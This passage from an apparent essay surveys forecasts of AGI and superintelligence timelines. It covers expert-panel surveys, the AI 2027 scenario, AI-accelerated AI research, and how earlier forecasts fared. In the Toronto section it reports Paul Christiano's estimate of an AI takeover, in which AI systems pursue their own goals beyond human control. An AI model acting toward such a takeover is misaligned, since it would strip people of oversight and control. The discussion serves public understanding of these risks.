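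Multiplying medians in this way gives an approximate result. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95, 80 and 40 percent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90, 50 and 20 percent. Their overall chances by 2050 are then 86, 40 and 8 percent, and the median is 40, the same as the product of the two medians. If the experts' second answers were instead 50, 20 and 90 percent, that product would still be 40, but the overall chances would be 48, 16 and 36 percent, with a median of 36. People who are confident that AGI will come probably also tend to expect it earlier, so the error is likely to be small.

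The result is fairly close to 2047, the date for all tasks in the older survey by Grace and colleagues, but far from its date for all occupations.

None of these dates is for superintelligence, which would have to be far more capable than the panel's AGI. The panel's answers imply less than a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. If superintelligence has to come after AGI, it is even less likely by then, which supports the prediction that it will not arrive soon. But superintelligence could come first, because the AGI in the question must be on sale at a reasonable price, and a company could build something much more capable and keep it for its own use.

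### A 23 percent chance of what?

The most quotable number in LEAP's first report is also the hardest to interpret. The institute described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone used it. A capability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a professional and cost no more than the professional's salary for the same amount of time.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
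|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person about eight hours | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Steady improvements to things like solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
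| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

The original report said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario was the best match. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal showed why a share of votes isn't the same as a probability. A poll that predicts 55 percent of the vote for a candidate doesn't mean she has a 55 percent chance of winning.

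In an example adapted from titotal, a forecaster sees a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scores this kind of answer by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. If someone with the same expectations of the panel answered 23 percent, they would believe the chance of rapid progress was only about 4 percent, an even larger gap.

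Nobody can recover what the panelists believed, because nobody knows which question each of them had in mind. The scenarios took up more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster said he had given his own probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid". The figure for the slow scenario was 28 percent, which leaves about half for the moderate one.

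The institute asked in this way because it can score a forecast of how the panel will vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It also said that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. Titotal accepted that this was only one question out of 18, but it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole. Titotal suggested asking panelists for their own probabilities as well as for the panel's likely vote, so that the institute could still score the forecasts and readers could see what the panelists believe.

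Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objects that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, so offering it as the minimum may have pushed answers upward. In late 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. The slow scenario has robots loading dishwashers before then, though the Metaculus criteria are stricter. In mathematics, however, AI had already gone well beyond the slow scenario by autumn 2026. With progress this uneven, a panelist in 2030 may have trouble choosing any of the three scenarios.

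### How widely experts disagree

The experts disagree more than a single median suggests. In the first three waves, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. The top quarter's forecasts of the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 were at least five times the bottom quarter's.

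Murphy and colleagues separate this disagreement from each expert's own uncertainty. For every numerical question, they combine the experts' forecasts into one distribution and calculate its variance, a standard measure of spread. The total variance is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their central values. Across the questions, individual uncertainty accounted for 49 percent of the total and disagreement for 51 percent. If all the experts agreed on their central values, the variance would fall by about half, but the typical error they should expect would fall by only about 30 percent, because it is proportional to the square root of the variance.

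Profession doesn't explain the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 pairwise comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The groups were small, so the study could have missed moderate differences, but the result counts against the popular idea that economists are skeptical and people in the industry enthusiastic. The finding about industry staff calls for some caution because the laboratories' response rate was low.

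The experts' written explanations suggest that they draw opposite lessons from the same events. One thought that nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress in the next five. Another thought progress over roughly the same period had been immense and expected highly autonomous systems within five years. Those who expected fast progress often cited the steady growth in the length of tasks AI can complete and the possibility of AI improving itself. Those who expected slow progress cited energy, training data and the need for a new kind of AI model. Several also made the bottleneck argument for slow adoption. One compared the economy to world shipping, where a large increase in traffic would make any delay in the Suez Canal much more costly.

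### What later waves asked

In two more waves in 2026, the institute asked panelists to assume either the slow or the rapid scenario and forecast what would follow, which avoids the problem with the vote shares. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid, where a catastrophe means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. For a much smaller disaster caused by AI, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median was 62 percent by 2050 with no scenario assumed.

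Experts surveyed from June 16 to July 7, 2026, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expected rapid progress to bring longer lives and faster economic growth in rich countries, but didn't expect it to make people noticeably more satisfied. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, whatever the pace of AI. Many panelists pointed out that the average had hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic.

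Turning these conditional forecasts into overall ones requires the probability of each scenario, which the flawed question left uncertain. If we leave out the moderate scenario, a 4 percent chance of rapid progress would make the overall risk of catastrophe by 2050 about 1.2 percent, while a 23 percent chance would make it about 1.9 percent.

Neither of these waves included the question about the date of AGI, so the panel's latest published answer is from May 2026. It predates the autumn's mathematical results, including OpenAI's solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025 the median expert had given only a 20 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve any of these problems by 2030. Some panelists will probably give earlier dates for AGI when the institute asks again. The dates may not move far, because the definition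 covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system can solve a famous mathematical problem and still be worse than a good professional at managing a project or negotiating a contract.

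## The case that AI will surpass people within a few years

People who expect AGI within a few years think the expert panel's median forecast of 2050 is about twenty years too late. Their main reason is that AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI. If this help keeps growing, each advance will take less time than the one before, and anyone who extrapolates from the pace of recent years will underestimate progress over the next few.

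### How AI could speed up its own development

Developers make AI more capable by training it on more chips and by finding algorithms that get more out of each chip. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, multiplies the number of training chips by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute", so a company that doubles both has four times as much. Effective compute has grown for many years, and models have improved with it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that his company's Opus 4.5 model, released in late 2025, could do about four hours of a person's work with 50 percent reliability.

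The newer part of the argument is that AI now does much of the work of finding better algorithms. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and tentatively attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

To double the overall pace of progress, AI has to make researchers far more than twice as fast. Suppose chips supply 40 percent of a company's yearly progress and algorithms supply 60 percent. If the chip supply grows no faster, doubling the total means raising the algorithms' contribution from 60 to 160, or about 2.7 times. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labor and experiments matter equally, so if the chips for experiments stay the same, research output rises only with the square root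 of labor. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the speed-up that Anthropic's researchers need today at very roughly tenfold. She compares it to living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would help more than having nine extra colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. This gives her estimate some support, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Lifland and colleagues warn that these reports may be too high.

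### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each improvement makes the next one. In a hypothetical company, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling of the algorithms' efficiency takes 12 months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If the second doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the first, it takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2, or 9 months. If it requires three times as much, it takes 18 months.

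A shortage of chips for experiments can turn acceleration into a slowdown. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.4 times as much research, so the 9 months lengthen to 12.7 months.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| The same, with a shortage of chips for experiments | 12 months | 12.7 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
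| Each doubling needs 3 times as much research, with no shortage | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

If the pattern in the first row continued forever, an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. That is impossible, so the process must stop at some point, and forecasters disagree about whether the gain before then would be modest or enormous. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, in a podcast by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil described a "software-only singularity", in which better algorithms alone, running on a fixed supply of chips, might produce ten years of progress in six months. He gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

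The answer depends on how much extra research each doubling requires, which nobody has measured well enough to settle the matter. The example is too pessimistic in assuming a fixed number of chips, because companies keep buying more. But a company must spend time training a new model before it gets the full benefit of a better algorithm. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added this delay to their forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, very fast acceleration became less likely. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

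### How the *AI 2027* dates have moved

The best-known account of such a loop is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, fully automated coding leads to superintelligence during 2027. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the AI 2027 scenario, which they co-wrote, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario puts the start of that step about 21 months after publication, and 21 divided by 0.65 is about 32 months. By July 2026 they had more data and raised the figure to about 75 percent, which would bring the start forward to about August 2027 and the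 end to December 2028.

Their forecasts moved later and then earlier again. The table includes superintelligence and two earlier milestones. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. The harder milestone is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which is AI so capable that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

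| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (the scenario) | Superintelligence | By the end of 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

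The move to later dates got the most press. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that superintelligence might now come closer to 2034. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that several articles about the change, including one in *The Guardian*, contained substantial errors. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved the dates earlier.

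The November revision came mostly from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 percent even under their most aggressive model. They conclude that the model was wrong, though they haven't established why. But the model may have been roughly right and the estimate too high, since such a surprising result is also a reason to doubt the measurement.

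They also tried several simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in how well AI chooses research directions. These put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures on its own staff. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say the modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusion.

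### What Christiano and Hinton said in Toronto

In the same week, Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world as humans do today, and people have no more chance of stopping them than one person has against the American military. He considers the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

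This is a forecast of lost control, which is harder to check than a forecast of capability. Christiano gave a capability forecast a week later in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe" one in three if nobody slows down. The expert panel's answers, by contrast, imply less than a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

His reasons included METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In his second lecture, he asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but said it also attracts more money and attention, according to *AI development unlikely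 to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026). He saw "really no evidence" that progress would slow within four years.

The comparison is reasonable, but the differences he concedes are large. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, while a company may have to spend months and a great deal of money on one experiment to find out whether a new training method works at full scale. The mathematical results show that AI can do original work where results are easy to check. This makes fast progress on algorithms more plausible but doesn't show how far that progress would go.

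Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, spoke at the same event. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports him saying that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, that nobody knows how to make sure it stays under control, and that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He gave no year, so his statement supports the general view that timelines are short more than it supports any particular date.

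### Company leaders' dates, and the ones now due

In March 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. By the end of that year, one of the best models could complete tasks that take people four hours about half the time. It could state more facts than anyone alive, but plenty of people could do jobs that it couldn't, so Musk was wrong on any ordinary reading of his claim.

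At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Predicts AI-Driven Biology Revolution by 2030*. With less than a month of 2026 left, that hasn't happened. Models can now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, but the most optimistic forecasters still think AI that can do all white-collar work is yet to come. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says current models lack basic learning abilities that a worker needs. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

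Amodei's prediction still has a year to come true. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028, which is close to even odds that he will be right or nearly right. He is more careful in his essays. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, says "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off.

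Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, shortened his forecast for AGI quickly during 2026, though none of his dates is due yet. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), in April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June he expected it in three to five years, and in October in two to three. The middle of his range therefore moved fourteen months closer in four months, from about June 2030 to about April 2029. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is a demanding standard. According to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, he has also proposed an "Einstein Test" of, roughly, whether AI that knew only the physics from before relativity could arrive at the theory by itself.

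### Do the forecasters gain from early dates?

Company leaders benefit when investors believe that AI will soon do almost everything. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis also runs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and Cotra points out that in the filing it describes its progress as possibly about to reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" research. This is better evidence than a remark on a stage, because a company can be penalized for false statements in such a filing, but Anthropic still has an incentive to encourage investors' expectations.

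The usual reply is that people with much less to gain, such as Hinton, hold the view too. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thought in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's summary of his interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel in August that he expected fully automated AI research around 2030 or 2031 and AI that outperforms everyone at any job around 2033. Salesmanship doesn't easily explain why Christiano, who speaks as a private citizen, wants companies, including the one whose foundation's board he sits on, to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft.

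Where forecasters work is also a poor guide to the dates they give. Erdil, who works for Hassabis's company, has a median about eleven years later than the middle of Hassabis's range. On the expert panel, industry members gave much the same answers as economists. Researchers who warn about AI have incentives too, because alarm brings attention and funding to their organizations, but financial incentives explain less about the forecasts than they first seem to.

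A bigger problem is that these people rely on the same evidence. METR's report changed the views of Christiano, Cotra, and Lifland and colleagues within the same few weeks, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help or comments. Christiano's podcast then helped convince the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that enormous changes may be months away. METR had access that outsiders lacked, but the published version lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. There are therefore far fewer independent reasons for early dates than independent people who now give them.

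### What would still take time

If the short-timeline view is right, most forecasts for single fields are too slow, because they assume that human researchers will keep making the discoveries. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that once powerful AI exists, biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this "the compressed 21st century" (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the benefits Amodei imagines, which include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

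A forecast that ends in 2046 depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrived in 2028, the compressed century would end between 2033 and 2038. If it arrived in 2040, Erdil's median, the compressed century would end between 2045 and 2050. With the panel's median, it would not have started by 2046.

Amodei concedes that AI can't replace animal experiments, hardware design or clinical trials with reasoning alone, and he is very skeptical that a century of progress could fit into one year. Suppose a medicine takes ten years to develop, and AI does four of those years' work ten times faster but can't shorten the other six. The medicine still takes 6.4 years. To get ten times as much progress, laboratories would have to run many more projects at once, which takes more buildings, equipment and trial volunteers. Hassabis also grants that testing drugs designed with AI takes time, according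 to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026).

Kokotajlo expects similar limits outside medicine. In an earlier interview with Rodriguez, he said that once AGI exists in data centers, the main bottleneck becomes giving it bodies and infrastructure in the physical world. Film and accounting need very little of either, so they could change within months of the breakthrough, while replacing a country's cars would still take factories and raw materials. Robots might build the factories faster, but existing factories would have to make the first robots.

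Governments could also stop the loop by law. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopted and enforced such a plan, superintelligence would not arrive in the next ten years, even if the short-timeline view is right about what companies could build.

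## How earlier forecasts turned out

For at least ten years, people have been forecasting that AI will bring large changes without superintelligence, and some of the dates they gave have arrived. In 2015 Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which reports about every five years, asked 17 experts how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel, which included Brooks and Brynjolfsson, answered in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The panel expected self-driving vehicles to transform cities and AI to enter almost every line of work. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought superhuman robots were probably impossible.

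### What the 2016 panel got right and wrong

Few of the panel's statements have a date of their own, so the table treats 2030 as the deadline unless the panel gave another.

| Field | What the panel expected | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Self-driving vehicles "soon" commonplace | Late |
| Transport | Traffic jams and parking problems obsolete | Not yet due, very unlikely |
| Transport | No flying passenger vehicles in common use | Not yet due, on course |
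| Healthcare | Software that sorts and double-checks scans, but no fully automated radiology before about 2031 | First part met, second not yet due |
| Home robots | Robot arms useful at home perhaps around 2025 | Late |
| Entertainment | Easy tools for making music and films, and devices that hold a conversation | Met early |
| Employment | AI replaces tasks, and few whole jobs, in the near term | Met |
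| Employment | AI replaces taxi and truck drivers | Late, only just begun |

The panel was optimistic about self-driving cars because they had just improved much faster than people had predicted. No team finished a desert race for driverless cars in 2004, but by 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles. The panel quoted another report's prediction that self-driving cars would be in wide use by 2020.

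Ten years later, people in several cities can hail a driverless taxi, but human drivers still make nearly all car trips. The panel saw driverless cars approaching the test date and assumed that majority use would follow almost immediately. Its traffic forecast was doubtful even if adoption had been that fast. The transport chapter notes that empty cars would add trips and that people might be willing to travel farther, which could increase total driving.

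AI100 was more careful and more accurate about medicine. In the same year that Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, the panel thought fully automated radiology was unlikely within fifteen years. It reasoned that a program that can tell a liver from a kidney still has to judge whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer. It also noted that regulators set strict rules for such judgements and that privacy rules make it hard to pool scans from different hospitals.

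The panel's broader medical forecast is almost impossible to grade. The panel thought AI "could" improve the health of millions, but only if doctors, nurses and patients came to trust it and governments and companies removed a list of obstacles. If little improves by 2030, the forecast could still be right, because those conditions may not have been met.

Home robots have developed more slowly than the panel hoped. Research laboratories had begun to buy cheap, safe robot arms, and the panel thought the skills developed with them might reach homes around 2025. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus still thought a reliable household robot was more than six years away. The panel also expected expensive, unreliable hardware to confine robots to narrow jobs, and so far it has.

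In entertainment, the panel expected amateurs to get better tools for filmmaking, composing music and choreography. They did, but AI now also produces songs and video clips from written descriptions. The panel had assumed that people would concentrate on what machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), AI100's third report, from November 2026, lists mathematics, software development and the creative industries as fields that AI is already transforming, though people had believed them beyond its reach.

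On employment, the panel was more restrained than the economists Frey and Osborne, who had estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. It expected AI to take over parts of jobs first, such as the document searches that junior lawyers do, and warned that new kinds of work are harder to imagine than the jobs people will lose. It called the replacement of all human jobs within one generation "highly unlikely". A generation from 2016 ends in the 2040s, so that forecast has about as much time left as the claim about 2046.

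The panel's largest error was about AI itself. It described each application as the product of years of specialized research and "careful, unique construction". It also expected some older methods to return as researchers ran into the limits of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Researchers instead trained much larger networks on much more data, and a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. The panel's forecast that no superhuman machine was imminent has held for ten years, but one of its main reasons, that AI was a collection of narrow tools, no longer applies. Smith reports that the 2026 panel thinks some risks once seen as science fiction are now emerging.

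A new panel reviewed the 2016 report five years later. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021) summarizes the panel's notes, which mostly concern ethics and security. The first panel had often paired a possible harm with a brighter future that "careful deployment" could bring, and the second pointed out that many of the harms were no longer hypothetical. The summary doesn't rate the accuracy of the forecasts.

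However, AI100's second panel did grade an older list, a set of challenges from the computer scientist Raj Reddy, in its 2021 report. It classed an accident-avoiding car as fully or significantly solved and mathematical discovery as still open. Five years later, AI had made hundreds of mathematical discoveries, while driverless cars still worked only in limited areas.

### Dates from surveys of AI researchers

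The surveys by Grace and colleagues are easier to check because respondents gave dates. In the first survey, in 2016, AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at various activities. The question was about capability, so a shop that still employs sales staff doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

| Activity | Median year given in 2016 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 | Met on time |
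| Writing high-school essays | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | Not yet due; a few driverless trucks in service |
| Working in retail | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |

If the researchers judged well, about half of such milestones should arrive by the median year. Only two of the six are due, and both arrived on time or early. Even with well-judged forecasts, that would happen about a quarter of the time, so it is very weak evidence that the researchers were too cautious.

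Researchers in the same survey also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, and AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals by about 2060. By the end of 2026, AI had settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed were still on Erdil's list of predictions for 2027.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The table shows the change in the estimated dates for a 50% chance of automating every task and every occupation.

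| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year over the first six years and by thirteen in the seventh, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Such jumps suggest that researchers had only a vague idea of when full automation would come, and that one impressive product could change their forecasts a great deal. The 2023 answers are three years old, so they predate reasoning models and AI's recent results in mathematics.

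The wording of the question also affects forecasts for individual jobs. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the 2023 answers. Some researchers had been asked how likely a change was by a given year, and their median forecast for retail sales work was a 50 percent chance by 2043. Others had been asked in what year the chance would reach a given level, and about 85 percent of them put the 50 percent point in 2043 or earlier. The retail forecast can therefore look early or late depending on which group is quoted.

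Combining the answers creates a further problem when opinion is split. Adamczewski found that one large group of researchers put the chance of every occupation being automated by 2080 or 2100 near 0 percent, while another put it near 100 percent. The combined date is roughly where the two groups balance, so it represents the opinion of few researchers.

He prefers to merge the questions about tasks and occupations, and to take the median researcher's probability for each year instead of the average. That gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. So the same survey can give a 50 percent chance by 2047, 2073 or 2116. The researchers also disagreed widely about 2048 itself, with a quarter giving a chance below 1 percent and another quarter giving one above 60 percent.

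### Brooks grades himself

Brooks was on the 2016 panel, but the forecasts he published alone on January 1, 2018, struck many readers as very pessimistic. They cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he has promised to grade them every January until 2050. For each event, he predicted that it would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime, by which he means not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that his forecasts "held up pretty well" and that overall he was "a little too optimistic".

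Brooks's best-known success was partly luck, as he admits. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that somebody had already written the key paper behind it. Large language models became the next big thing in 2023, and their key paper dates from June 2017. But Brooks did not know that language models would be the breakthrough. He was forecasting how fast research turns into hype, which helps predict when a change will come but is much less useful for predicting which jobs it will affect.

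He also nearly made a bad forecast. In 2018, with Bitcoin at around $13,000, he almost predicted when it would fall to $200, but decided he knew too little about the market. Leaving out subjects he didn't understand probably helped his record as much as his general pessimism did.

The form of his forecasts helps Brooks too. A forecast that something will happen no earlier than 2025 is correct even if it never happens, so anyone could get a perfect record by making such forecasts about impossible inventions. Brooks recognized this in his January 2022 update, when he began marking such a forecast as slightly too optimistic if the event still hadn't happened years after the date. He did so for one about self-driving cars, whose deployment had shown "very little movement".

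Brooks also decides what counts as the event. In 2018, a self-driving car meant one that nobody at a company helped remotely. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and stationary robotaxis blocked intersections. Waymo, which runs them, said its cars treat a dark signal as a stop sign but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. A passenger would reasonably say that those cars have no driver. Brooks has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for cases like this, where a technology seems to have arrived but depends on people out of sight. The category is defensible, but it also lets a pessimist avoid admitting that something came sooner than he expected.

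The rapid growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket was a surprise that went against Brooks's general view that machines spread slowly. The rocket had launched 46 times in the eight years before his forecasts, and eight years later the total was 582. Brooks calls this growth, about 38 percent a year, very high for any complex technology. He had made no prediction about Falcon 9, so it isn't an error on the scorecard. About half of the launches were for SpaceX itself, largely to put up its internet satellites. A company that makes, uses and pays for a machine can avoid many of the delays of persuading customers to change how they work.

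Brooks has added five forecasts for the decade to January 2036. One is that robots on sale will still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands. Another is that walking humanoid robots will remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system. If either forecast proves wrong, physical work will probably change sooner than the earlier record suggests.

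### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts tried to predict long-term risks and persuade each other. On the questions the institute could check by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate and did much better than educated members of the public, but both expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, so participants had less evidence than forecasters had a few months later.

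LEAP's panelists, who began forecasting in 2025, could learn from that experience. The median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The early solution is consistent with the forecast, because events with a 60 percent chance often happen, and some happen early. The 20 percent chance the experts gave for 2030 is a better guide to how surprised they should have been. If they spread it evenly over the roughly five years remaining, they gave the first year only about 4 percent.

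A second LEAP forecast nearly came true while the survey was still open. The panelists predicted what METR's 80-percent time horizon would be at the end of 2026. This is the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the gain that the experts expected over eight months came in less than three weeks. The result had also already passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours.

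The experts' forecast may not be as bad as it looks. METR's figure jumps whenever it tests a stronger model, so a forecast that is right about the trend can look badly wrong just after a jump. Mythos also had its abilities before METR published the result. Still, the median expert expected the time horizon to slightly more than double in eight months, and it doubled with most of that time left.

### Too slow on mental work, too fast on machines?

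In most of these cases, forecasters expected AI to do desk work later than it did and expected machines in streets and homes too early. But the forecasts about mental work are mostly about what AI would be able to do, while the famous ones about cars are mostly about how widely people would use them. The pattern could therefore have little to do with whether the work is mental or physical, and instead reflect the difference between capability and adoption. The cases below treat capability and adoption separately.

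| | When machines can do it | When most people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work | Too slow on mathematics, school essays and creative work; about right on translation | Mixed: chatbots spread very quickly, but radiologists still read scans, as the 2016 panel expected |
| Physical work | Too fast on folding laundry and household robot arms | Too fast on self-driving cars |

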